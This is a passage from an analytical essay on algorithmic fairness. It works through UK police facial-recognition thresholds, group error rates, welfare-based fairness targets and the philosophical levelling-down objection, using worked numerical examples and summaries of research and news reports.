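Comparing the thresholds by total error requires knowing the share of searches, s, that are for people in the database. This share replaces the base rate in the formula for a group's error rate. The next table shows the error rates assuming s is one half for every group, along with an overall rate weighted by the number of arrests in each group. The arrest figures come from the laboratory's report and exclude people outside these six groups.

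| Person in the picture | Share of arrests | Error at 0.80 | Error at 0.85 | Error at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| White women | 13.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| White men | 69.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

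Of these three settings, 0.80 has the lowest overall error. The minimax choice, which keeps the worst group's error as low as possible, is 0.85, where that error is 2.4%. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 adds about 0.7 mistakes per hundred searches overall. Error rates fall for Black women and Asian people but rise for white people and Black men. Black women are worst off at 0.80, and a designer limited to these settings cannot help them without making white people and Black men worse off, so the harm to those two groups is necessary harm.

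Moving from 0.85 to 0.90 adds another 3.1 mistakes per hundred searches and raises the error rate of all six groups. It also widens the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates from 2.0 points to 8.0. Judged by total error, the change does unnecessary harm, even though it makes the false match rates exactly equal.

Someone who considers a false match much worse than a miss might still prefer the stricter setting of 0.90. For Black women to gain from it, a false match would have to be nearly seven times as bad as a miss. Black men and white people would not gain however bad a false match was considered, because the test recorded no false matches for them at 0.85.

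These results depend on s. If only a fifth of searches were for people in the database, 0.85 would have a slightly lower overall error than 0.80 (0.63% against 0.67%), so choosing the minimax setting would not reduce accuracy. Asian men would do a little better at 0.90 than at 0.85 (0.2% error against 0.4%), but every other group would do worse, including Black women, who would still be the worst-off group at 0.85.

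Separate thresholds would reduce the loss. Using 0.85 for Asian people and Black women and 0.80 for everyone else would lower the overall error to 0.6% when s is one half, and no group would have a higher error rate than with 0.85 for all. The police would have to judge the sex and ethnicity of an unknown person, perhaps from a blurred picture, and then apply the stricter or looser threshold accordingly. An authority that refuses to do this has to accept a larger loss of accuracy to equalise error rates, as with the group-blind models in earlier sections.

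### From the laboratory to real searches

The laboratory's photographs were sharp and well framed, and most real ones are probably worse. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found about nine in ten of the people who were in the test database. If it did as well in real searches, and the police chiefs' stricter threshold was no higher than 0.90, then a 14% rate of possible matches means that at most about 15% of searches were for people in the database. At the old setting, 56% of searches returned possible matches, so at least 41% of all searches, or nearly three-quarters of those with possible matches, would have returned only the wrong people.

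The other explanation is that the software does much worse on real pictures. When a picture is blurred, even the right person gets a low similarity score, so a strict threshold discards many correct matches. In that case the forces' complaint was justified, and they lost much more than the test suggests. Both explanations may be partly true. Police inspectors later found that officers had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

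The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. With the same mix of people, a false match rate of 0.2% in the test database could rise to as much as 19% in the real one.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use now. The Home Office does say that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, so the operational false match rates in the same test would be roughly those in the 0.80 row or higher.

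Whom the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women would make up 9% of the closest wrong candidates, although they account for 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests, but would still be the largest group of wrong candidates because police would search for so many of them. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can affect candidate lists more than bias in the algorithm does.

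### Whether human review catches the false matches

The Home Office relies on operators and investigators to reject wrong candidates. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Booth later described one in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly ten hours. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before.

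The force told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed to the arrest. It denied that the arrest was unlawful and said that officers had made their own visual comparison. That comparison was not fully independent, because the software had already selected someone who looked similar. One case can't show how often such arrests happen, but it does show that officers don't discard every false match and that some of the matches counted as false can lead to arrests.

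The police inspectorate for England and Wales published its findings on police use of retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

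CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives further figures from the inspection. In the year to March 2026, police made 291,341 searches, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If this percentage was calculated the same way as the earlier 56%, police now get possible matches more often than before the attempt to make the system fairer. That would not necessarily mean more successful identifications, because possible matches include wrong candidates.

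### Replacing the software

In 2024, police chiefs were choosing between settings of a search algorithm last updated in 2021. The same vendor's products had improved, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Between an update in 2018 and a version submitted for testing in 2024, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. A newer version may therefore have prevented harm that was unavoidable with the old software.

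The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company and says that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. That is a weaker standard than equality. At a setting of 0.85, the old software's false match rates were 0.6% for Black people and zero for white people, but the test included too few people for that difference to be statistically significant. A difference of that size could affect many searches of the much larger national database.

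Good results in testing may also not carry over into use. The City of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of data to select welfare applications for further investigation. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, says that the city revised the model after tests revealed bias. In a live pilot some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. We can't use this failure to measure how much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates, because the piloted model never treated the groups equally.

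In Britain, the law is changing along with the software. The Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Three weeks later, the Home Affairs Committee announced a parliamentary inquiry into police technology in *New inquiry* (2026), citing concerns that included bias in facial recognition.

### Was the harm necessary?

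In the laboratory's data, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 involved necessary harm, at least for a police force that has only the old software and uses one threshold for everyone. Raising it further, to 0.90, was almost entirely unnecessary when judged by total error.

The change that police chiefs made in 2024 cannot be classified in this way, because they have not disclosed either threshold and the fall from 56% to 14% combines correct matches with wrong ones. To separate the two, investigators could take a random sample of searches that returned candidates at the old setting but none at the stricter one, and check how often the right person was on the list. If that was rare, the police gave up a fairer setting to recover leads that were mostly worthless. If it was common, the stricter setting would have left crimes unsolved, including some whose victims came from the groups it was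 meant to protect.

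## Welfare costs and targets other than equality

In the facial-recognition test, Black women would gain from the strictest threshold only if a false match were nearly seven times as bad as a miss. Error rates can't show whether it is, because they count mistakes without measuring the harm each one does. Economists combine harms and benefits to different people in a welfare function. Such a function can justify some losses of accuracy and rule out others, and a designer could derive several targets from it to use instead of equal risk.

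### When more mistakes do less harm

Suppose that in the worked example, a missed case of the disease does k times as much harm as a false alarm. In cell 2, 32% of people have the disease, so for every hundred people in the cell, predicting "negative" misses 32 cases and predicting "positive" causes 68 false alarms. "Positive" therefore does less harm when k is above 68/32, or about 2.1. A clinic that accepts such a value of k would predict "positive" in cell 2 even if it did not care about fairness, although this adds about seven mistakes per hundred people.

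If k is 5, group A benefits as well. The next table gives the average harm per person, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed case as 5.

| Rule | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Negative" in both cells | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.680 |
| "Positive" in cell 2 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.496 |
| "Positive" in cell 2 and for an eighth of cell 1 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.542 |

Moving from the first rule to the second raises A's error rate from 8% to 20%, yet A is better off because the clinic catches half of A's cases instead of none. Moving from the second rule to the equal-risk rule harms A and helps B, because a quarter of B's members in cell 1 have the disease. This last step made both groups worse off when the clinic only counted mistakes, so it was unnecessary harm, but with these costs it is a trade-off between the groups. Under the equal-risk rule, B also suffers more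 than twice as much harm as A, so the groups are no longer equal in the sense that matters to patients. A designer who knows the costs should put them into the loss function before measuring group risks or a price.

Costs can also vary from person to person. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, define welfare as the average value that people receive from correct predictions:

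W(h) = E[ v × 1{h(X) = Y} ]

If welfare is the total worth of correct predictions to the people concerned, the most accurate model can have arbitrarily poor welfare. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 to each of 99 people and 1,000 to one other person. A model that is wrong only about that last person is 99% accurate but provides about 9% of the possible welfare.

Only the people themselves know v, and anyone who expects to get better predictions by reporting a high value will exaggerate. Sadi and colleagues propose an auction among the people in the training data. Each person's bid becomes the weight on their error in training. Each person the trained model predicts correctly pays the lowest bid that would still have got them a correct prediction, which is often zero. Under this payment rule, nobody gains by misstating their value, and people who use the finished model later pay nothing.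 For a large class of linear methods, the number of people who pay stays below a fixed limit however large the training set is. In experiments with simulated values, welfare often rose with little loss of accuracy.

The method assumes that people want correct predictions about themselves. Patients usually do, but a defendant who will reoffend benefits from a wrong prediction that they won't. Bids depend on wealth as well as need, so a poor patient may bid less than a rich one for a diagnosis that matters equally to both.

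### Weights on groups

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, separate what a person gains from how much society values that gain:

welfare = E[ w(X) × u ]

Here u is the benefit to a person, and w is the weight a policymaker gives that person. Accuracy is the special case in which every correct prediction brings the same benefit and everyone has the same weight. Ordinary training, which maximizes accuracy, therefore reflects a view about how to distribute benefits, even if nobody chose that view.

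For two groups, the corresponding measure of harm is

harm = 0.8 × c_A × R_A + 0.2 × c_B × R_B

where c_A and c_B are the amounts that an error for a member of each group counts. The weight c_B might be larger because an error does more damage to members of B, who may find it harder to pay for a second opinion. It might also be larger because the policymaker gives priority to B.

Moving from "negative" in both cells to the minimax point, where the worst group risk is lowest, raises A's risk by 0.12 and lowers B's by 0.12. The harm falls only if

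0.2 × 0.12 × c_B > 0.8 × 0.12 × c_A

that is, if an error for a member of B counts more than four times as much as one for a member of A. Someone who defends the minimax point by weighing the harms in this way has to defend that ratio. No positive weights can justify going on to the equal-risk rule, because both groups' risks rise.

Group weights rarely lead to a compromise in this example. The Pareto front is a straight line, so a weight ratio below four selects one end and a ratio above four selects the other. A policymaker who prefers a point in between needs a function in which errors count for more as a group's risk rises. For instance, minimising 0.8 × R_A³ + 0.2 × R_B³ over the front gives B a risk of about 0.293, twice A's 0.147.

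### A penalty on the gap

A designer who dislikes inequality itself can add a penalty for it, as in one of the objectives that Liang and colleagues describe. In a simple form, the designer minimises

global risk + λ × |R_A − R_B|

with λ as the price that the designer would pay to close the gap by one unit. The worked example has two stages:

- Closing the first 24 points of the gap adds 0.072 to the global risk, or 0.072 / 0.24 = 0.30 per unit.
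- Closing the last 4 points adds 0.082, or 0.082 / 0.04 = 2.05 per unit.

The designer would keep the most accurate rule if λ is below 0.30, choose the minimax point if λ is between 0.30 and 2.05, and make the risks equal only if λ is above 2.05. Closing the last few points of the gap loses almost seven times as much accuracy per point as closing the rest.

The penalty is less innocent than it looks. As long as B has the higher risk, the objective is the same as

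(0.8 − λ) × R_A + (0.2 + λ) × R_B

Once λ exceeds 0.8, A's risk has a negative weight, so the designer counts an extra error about a member of A as an improvement even if it helps nobody in B. Anyone who chooses the equal-risk rule under this objective is therefore doing more than giving B priority.

Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which subjects divided payoffs between people. In one, by Raymond Fisman and colleagues, 31% of subjects chose allocations that were more equal but worse for everyone. Other experiments found that only a minority chose this way. The subjects divided payoffs between individuals, so the results are only indirect evidence about what people would accept in a medical test or loan decision.

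### How a tighter constraint can hurt both groups

Many fairness methods limit the gap between groups instead of penalising it. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, argue that a stricter limit can leave both groups worse off, including the disadvantaged one.

Their result concerns the linear soft-margin support vector machine, which separates people into positive and negative cases with a straight boundary. Training favours a wide margin on either side of the boundary and penalises each person who falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary to at most ε. This approximates the usual fairness requirements and is easier to optimise. A group's welfare is measured by the share of its members whom the model labels positive, whether or not the label is correct. This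 measure suits loans and job offers, which people want even when the correct label for them is negative, but it does not suit diagnoses.

Hu and Chen compare outcomes for three parties: the two groups and the organisation that trains the model. Whenever the constraint affects the solution, tightening it raises the organisation's training loss. A small enough change may move the boundary without passing anyone, so the organisation's loss rises and neither group gains. With a larger change, the first person the boundary passes may lose a positive label. That person's group is then worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the organisation's loss still rises. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the stricter constraint will sometimes mean choosing an outcome that is worse for all three parties. On the Adult income data, they find that group welfare rises and falls as ε changes, and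 that both groups do worse at some stricter settings than at a looser one.

The paper counts labels incorrectly because it treats everyone inside the margin as misclassified. A person can be inside the margin and still on the correct side of the boundary, so the changes the paper identifies are not always changes of label. The algorithm for drawing the welfare curves has the same flaw.

The conclusion holds all the same, as a simpler case shows. A lender has two equally large groups of applicants. Strong applications make up 60% of those from the first group and 30% of those from the second. In both groups, 80% of strong applicants would repay and 20% of weak ones would. The most accurate rule approves all the strong applicants and nobody else. It approves 86% of the people in the first group who would repay, but only 63% of those in the second. Suppose a regulator requires the lender, which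 may not use group membership, to halve this gap. The lender has two basic options:

- Approve a random half of the weak applicants as well, which raises the error rate from 20% to 36.5%.
- Turn away a random half of the strong applicants, which raises it to 33.5%.

Rejecting more applicants is the more accurate option, so the lender cuts approvals from 60% to 30% in the first group and from 30% to 15% in the second. The regulator has halved the gap in approval rates, but each group now gets half as many loans.

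Tightening a constraint does not always have this effect. If there were more strong applicants than weak ones, approving some weak applicants would be the more accurate way to narrow the gap, and both groups would receive more loans. The effect on welfare depends on the data and on what the organisation maximises, so a regulator who cares about access to loans needs to look at the number of approvals as well as the gap. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes equalising the groups' welfare instead. This measures what the regulator cares about, but an organisation can also equalise welfare by making the better-off group worse off.

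### Targets other than equal risk

A designer can set a target for the group risks instead of choosing welfare weights. The table uses 0-1 loss again and gives the best group-blind rule in the worked example for each of the main proposed targets.

| Target | Risk of A | Risk of B | Global risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest global risk (most accurate) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.136 |
| No group worse off than under the most accurate rule | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.136 |
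| Lowest worst-group regret | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.172 |
| No group's risk above 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.172 |
| Equal relative improvement over a coin flip | 0.154 | 0.286 | 0.180 |
| A true positive rate of at least 40% in each group | 0.188 | 0.252 | 0.201 |
| Lowest worst-group risk (minimax) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.208 |
| Equal risk | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.290 |

Every row except the last is on the Pareto front.

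**Lowest worst-group risk.** This target assumes that a given risk is equally bad for every group, whatever causes it, and that only the highest group risk matters. The main objection is that it sets no limit on how much other groups may lose. In the worked example, the clinic makes four more mistakes about members of A for each mistake it avoids about members of B. If B were only 1% of the population, the ratio would be 99 to 1 and the same rule would still meet the target. Much of B's risk is noise that no model can remove, so A loses accuracy to reduce the small part that a shared model can change.

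**Lowest worst-group regret.** A group's regret is the gap between its risk and the lowest risk possible for that group. Minimising the larger regret assumes that a group has no claim to compensation for noise, and that a point of avoidable error matters equally in every group. Balashankar and colleagues describe a case that makes the first assumption attractive. In a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with cardiac symptoms, several symptoms predicted heart attacks in white men, but none did in white women. Equal accuracy would mean giving up most of what doctors can learn about the men. But the same assumption also means that an institution isn't held responsible for poor records. If a clinic records too little about group B, even the best model for B will have a high risk, so B's regret can be low even though better records would reduce its risk.

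**Equal relative improvement.** Han and colleagues object to the other assumption behind regret, that a point of avoidable error matters equally everywhere. They measure how far a model moves each group from a baseline towards the best model for that group:

relative improvement = (baseline risk − group risk) / (baseline risk − group's lowest possible risk)

They then make the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. With two groups, this gives both the same fraction.

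For the table, the baseline is a coin flip, with a risk of 0.5 for each group. The lowest possible risks are 0.08 for A and 0.24 for B, so A can improve by 0.42 and B by 0.26. If p is the probability of predicting "positive" in cell 2, the front consists of rules with risks of 0.08 + 0.12p and 0.36 − 0.12p. Equal fractions require

(0.42 − 0.12p) / 0.42 = (0.14 + 0.12p) / 0.26

which gives p = 0.618 and the risks in the table.

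Han and colleagues show the difference from regret with an example from North Dakota, in which one formula predicts everyone's income from age. Compared with predicting the average income for everybody, using age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

| Target | White workers | Non-white workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest worst-group regret | −74% | 82% |
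| Equal relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

The negative figure arises because non-white workers could gain about 10 times as much as white workers. If white workers could gain at most 1 unit, a result of −74% leaves them 1.74 units short of their best model. A result of 82% leaves non-white workers 18% of about 10 units short, or about 1.8 units, which is nearly the same. The regrets are equal even though non-white workers receive most of their possible improvement and white workers end up worse off than before.

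The same units can also be used to defend regret. Equalising the percentages improves predictions for the average white worker by about 1.3 units and worsens them for the average non-white worker by about 2.5. White workers' −74% looks dramatic partly because age was such a weak predictor for them. The choice between percentages and units depends on whether a unit of error does the same harm in both groups. If it does, as with a missed diagnosis, converting the gains into percentages loses useful information.

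North Dakota is an extreme case, but smaller differences are common. Han and colleagues made 400 comparisons, covering each state, two ways of dividing workers into groups and four single features. One group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of comparisons, and the two were within about 25% of each other in only 27%. With all four features together, non-white workers in North Dakota could still gain about three times as much as white workers.

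Relative improvement is based on a bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. For two groups, it is the only target that meets four conditions. The result must be on the Pareto front. Swapping the groups' names must not matter, nor must changing the units in which one group's risk is measured. A wider choice of models must not hurt a group if the baseline and the other group's lowest risk stay the same. With more than two groups, no target meets all four conditions, so the last has to be weakened. Han and colleagues recommend that designers decide which conditions matter for their purpose, and do not claim that their target is right everywhere.

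The main objection to relative improvement is that its result depends on the baseline. Suppose the designer replaces the coin flip with a clinic's badly trained model, which has a risk of 0.26 for A and 0.46 for B. Equal relative improvement then gives A a risk of 0.134 and B a risk of 0.306. A does better than it did with the coin-flip baseline, and B does worse. The clinic's model already served A better, which leaves A less to gain, so the old inequality carries over into the new model. The target of Balashankar and colleagues, which compares each group's accuracy with its own best accuracy, is the same calculation with a baseline that is always wrong. It gives risks of about 0.146 for A and 0.294 for B.

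A designer can cap each group's risk instead of equalising it. The designer chooses the highest acceptable risk, then minimises global risk among the models that keep every group at or below it. This assumes that differences between groups no longer need correcting once every group's risk is low enough. In the worked example, global risk rises by 0.6 points for each point the cap is lowered from 0.36 to 0.24, and no group-blind rule can meet a cap below 0.24.

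One objection to a cap is that someone has to choose its value. A cap of 0.36 changes nothing, and a cap of 0.20 rules out every available model. But a cap that no available model meets can still be useful. If a clinic stopped using the test to save money, it could not get B's risk below 0.36, and a cap of 0.30 would require it to bring the test back or stop using the model. The other targets in the table cannot require this because they only compare the models the clinic has chosen to consider.

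**Minimum rates for each group.** *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends setting a minimum acceptable level for whichever rate matters most, and calls this "levelling up". Total accuracy can be the wrong measure for a rare cancer, since a model that never predicts cancer is more than 99% accurate if fewer than 1% of people have it. A hospital would do better to require the model to catch at least a set share of the cancers in every group. Unlike requiring equal rates, setting a minimum gives the designer no reason to catch fewer cases in one group because the model misses more in another.

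In the worked example, predicting "positive" for 90% of the people in cell 2 catches 45% of A's cases and 40% of B's, which meets a minimum of 40%. Raising the minimum to 50% increases the risks much more, to 0.272 for A and 0.280 for B, nearly as high as under the equal-risk rule. Even with everyone in cell 2 labelled positive, the clinic catches only 44% of B's cases, so it must also predict "positive" for a tenth of cell 1, where each additional case caught comes with about ten false alarms. In return, the clinic catches more cases in both groups.

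A model can meet a minimum on one rate by doing badly on another. For example, labeling everyone positive catches every case but maximizes false alarms. The designer therefore also needs to limit false alarms or the number of people selected, and the result depends on both the minimum and the limit.

**No group worse off than before.** The designer may change an existing model only if no group's risk rises. This treats each group as entitled to its current accuracy. If the clinic already uses the most accurate group-blind rule, it cannot help B, because any change would raise A's risk, which is already as low as possible. If the clinic starts from the badly trained model, every rule on the Pareto front is allowed, including the one that leaves B's risk at 0.36. The main objection is that the standard protects the status quo, however it came about. Han and colleagues prove that their own target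 meets this standard whenever the baseline is one of the available models. Keeping the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the model that maximises the smallest relative improvement cannot give any group less than zero. Minimising regret does not guarantee this, as the example of white workers in North Dakota shows.

### When the model may use group membership

Most of these disagreements concern how two groups should share one model. If the clinic may use group membership, it can give each group its own best rule, with a risk of 0.08 for A and 0.24 for B. Both regrets are zero, each group receives all of its possible improvement, and neither is worse off than under the most accurate group-blind rule. Both risks are below a cap of 0.30. The higher risk is as low as it can be, so these risks also meet the minimax target. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that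 when group membership is available, the worse-off group has its lowest possible risk at every point on their frontier between accuracy and fairness.

Two targets in the table still require a change. The group-aware rule detects none of A's cases, so to meet a minimum true positive rate of 40%, the clinic would have to predict "positive" for four-fifths of A's members in cell 2. It would then find some of A's cases, but A's risk would rise to 0.176. Equal risk would raise it further, to 0.24.

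## Whether harm that helps no group can be justified

If the clinic in the worked example uses group membership, it can reach equal risk only by raising group A's error rate from 8% to 24%, and its predictions about group B stay the same. Anyone who defends equal risk here has to explain why a clinic should make some patients worse off without helping the others. Philosophers debated such choices long before algorithmic fairness researchers did.

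### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) named the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*. He aimed it at people who think that inequality is bad in itself, apart from its effects. On their view, removing an inequality makes things better in one way, however it happens. Many people find this absurd, because it implies that there would be something good about a natural disaster that ruined the better-off and helped nobody, or about blinding everyone who can see in a world where some people are blind.

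Applied to error rates, the objection has three premises:

1. Moving to equal risk makes some people worse off.
2. It makes nobody better off.
3. A change that is better for nobody is not better in any respect.

Equal risk therefore has nothing in its favour when a designer reaches it by harming one group without helping any other. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that levelling down is wrong on balance, which most egalitarians accept because they value welfare as well as equality. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderate" if they think the benefits lost by levelling down always outweigh the gain in equality, and "strong" if they think the gain sometimes outweighs the loss. Parfit (2012) later denied that moderates escape the levelling-down objection. Their theory can be right that levelling down is wrong on balance and still be mistaken in counting the added equality in its favour.

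The force of the objection varies with what the model is for, as these three cases show:

- A cancer screen finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. The clinic goes back to an older scanner for A, which finds only 70%. It now misses 200 more cancers for every 1,000 people in A who have the disease.
- A public fund has money for 50 business loans. Credit records help it choose between applicants from A, but applicants from B have no records. The fund decides to ignore the records.
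- A police force uses the facial-recognition software described earlier at a threshold of 0.80. It lowers the threshold for pictures of white people until false matches are as common for them as for Black people, at 5.5% instead of 0.04%.

The cancer screen fits the premises exactly, but in the police search a few people gain, because a lower threshold also reduces misses. By the National Physical Laboratory's figures, police would find four to ten more suspects for every 1,000 searches for white people who are in the database, and would get about 55 more false matches for every 1,000 searches for white people who are not in it.

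It also matters whether "nobody" refers to groups or to individuals. When the group-blind clinic moves from the minimax point to equal risk, both groups' error rates rise. But for every 1,000 members of B, the new rule catches 25 cases that the old one missed, so 25 people are better off. They gain only by luck, because the move improves nobody's chance of a correct prediction. For a member of B in cell 1, the chance of a wrong prediction rises from 25% to 31%.

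In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that assessing harm means examining the organisation that uses the algorithm. For example, a false match leads to an arrest only if officers accept it. If Narayanan is right, a table of error rates cannot show that a change helps nobody or that unequal error rates have harmed anyone.

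### Caring about the gap itself

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends equality by arguing that levelling down has some merit even if it helps nobody. He traces much of the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, under which one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone.

Temkin's main counterexample is an afterlife in which mass murderers fare better than saints. Even if this arrangement is worse for nobody than one in which everyone gets what they deserve, many people would think it worse in one respect, because it is unjust. If injustice can make an outcome worse without being worse for anyone, unfair inequality might do so too. Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world in which only some people are, but he would not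 blind anyone to bring it about, because equality "is not all that matters."

Parfit also doubts the Slogan, but he thinks the objection is strong, though not decisive, even without it. His alternative, the Priority View, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. On the Priority View, the clinic has a strong reason to improve predictions for B but no reason to worsen them for A.

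Temkin's argument may not support equal risk even if it is sound, because he is concerned with inequality between individuals. Making group error rates equal can increase that kind of inequality. Pick two people at random from the worked example. Under the best group-aware rule, the chance that the model is right about one and wrong about the other is

2 × 0.112 × 0.888 ≈ 20%

After the clinic raises A's risk to match B's, the chance is

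2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 36%

So a defender of equal risk needs a reason to care about groups in particular. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes one, which is that comparing groups can serve as a check for structural injustice. But the gap in error rates is then only a symptom of injustice, and closing it by replacing correct predictions about A with wrong ones would hide the symptom and leave the injustice in place.

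People can also simply prefer a smaller gap, and Liang and colleagues allow for this in their definition of dominance. One pair of group risks dominates another if neither risk is higher, the gap is no wider, and at least one of the three is smaller. In the worked example, the minimax point has lower risks (0.20 and 0.24) than the equal-risk rule (0.29 for both groups), but does not dominate it because its gap is wider. Liang and colleagues show that every undominated pair is the best choice under some preference of this kind, but they do not say whether anyone should have such preferences. The fact that someone prefers equality is not enough to justify to a patient in A why the clinic uses an older scanner for them.

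The previous section's penalty on the gap between the groups' error rates measures how much weight a moderate egalitarian can give to that gap. In the worked example, they can treat each percentage point of the gap as equivalent to just under 0.8 mistakes per hundred people without favouring a change that only adds mistakes.

Other egalitarians object to how an inequality came about rather than to inequality itself. Parfit calls this a deontic view and points out that it avoids the objection. A deontic egalitarian can hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down. Black people would then have a claim against the police to fewer false matches, and falsely matching more white people would not meet that claim. If a lender leaves one group's records incomplete through neglect, that group has a claim to better records. But if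 the cancer screen works less well for B only because of a biological difference that nobody knows how to measure, nobody has done wrong, and a deontic egalitarian may find nothing to correct.

### The case against levelling down in machine learning

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied this objection to algorithmic fairness. In one of their examples, a hospital can close a gap in cancer detection by finding fewer cancers in the better-served group, but more people then go untreated and no additional patient gets a diagnosis. They blame the way researchers usually define the task, which is to shrink the gap between groups while preserving as much total accuracy as possible. Worsening predictions for one group often does this with the smallest loss of accuracy, so designers may adopt strict egalitarianism without meaning to.

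Mittelstadt and his co-authors leave open that levelling down could be justified in some cases. They consider possible justifications from philosophy and equality law, and conclude that researchers do not do the measurement, reporting and analysis that a justification would need. A clinic that wanted to use the older scanner would at least have to show how many cancers the scanner would miss and what anyone would gain in return. The paper proposes setting minimum rates for every group.

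Replacing equality with another principle does not always prevent levelling down. Suppose a designer thinks everyone should have enough of some benefit, and so requires the same share of each group to be above a threshold. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that the designer could meet this requirement by lowering the share in every group. Levelling down comes from requiring groups to match, whatever quantity is compared. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where fairness constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether such constraints are appropriate.

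### Pressure to collect better data

According to several arguments for equal risk, levelling down can help someone. Hardt, Price and Srebro, whose correction Martinez and colleagues applied to their minimax models, argued in 2016 that equalising error rates improves incentives. They reasoned that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the badly served group to the organisation, which can recover the loss by predicting better.

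In the worked example, equal risk makes the incentive to improve predictions for B five times as strong. Without the constraint, the group-aware clinic's overall error rate is 0.8 times A's noise plus 0.2 times B's, so reducing B's noise by one percentage point prevents 0.2 mistakes per hundred people. Under equal risk, the overall error rate equals B's noise, so the same reduction prevents one mistake per hundred. In general, the incentive grows by a factor of one over B's share of the population, so the increase is largest for small groups, which ordinary training tends to neglect.

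The new test described earlier, which lowers B's noise from 0.24 to 0.08, would prevent 3.2 mistakes per hundred people without the equal-risk constraint and 16 with it. If the clinic would buy the test only to prevent at least ten mistakes per hundred people, it would buy it only under equal risk. The drawback is that the clinic gains nothing by improving predictions for A until predictions for B are as accurate as those for A.

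A regulator could create nearly as much pressure with a fine. Suppose the clinic pays a fine equivalent to 0.7 mistakes per hundred people for each percentage point of the gap. Reducing B's noise by one point is then worth 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 mistakes, and the new test is worth 14.4, so the clinic would still buy it. But making A's predictions worse by one point would add 0.8 mistakes per hundred people and save only 0.7 in fines, so the clinic would have no reason to level down.

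Either kind of pressure works only if the organisation bears the loss and can reduce it. A lender loses money when it misjudges borrowers, and it may be able to obtain rent payment records for people with little credit history. When a clinic uses a worse scanner, most of the harm falls on patients. In the police example, most of the harm falls on the people falsely matched, and the force even gets more leads, so it has little reason to look for better software. British police chiefs did impose the stricter threshold in 2024, despite its drawbacks for the police, but they reversed it within a month.

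Using patients to put pressure on a clinic is also open to a moral objection. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) separates the choice of a fairness metric from the morality of the method that achieves it, using the correction by Hardt and his co-authors as its example. The distinction matters here because a good aim may not justify deliberately giving someone a wrong diagnosis. Parfit draws a similar line about redistribution. If the wind blows more manna into some people's laps, he thinks that taking the surplus does not injure them or use them as a means, but that killing one person to save many does. Giving patients in A worse scans so that the clinic will collect data about B is closer to the killing, because it injures some people to benefit others.

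Better data can also remove the dilemma. Liang and colleagues note that if new inputs turned a group-skewed problem into a group-balanced one, designers would no longer have to consider making both groups worse off to narrow the gap. That possibility is a good reason to collect the data, but it doesn't justify making predictions less accurate in the meantime.

### Competition for the same places

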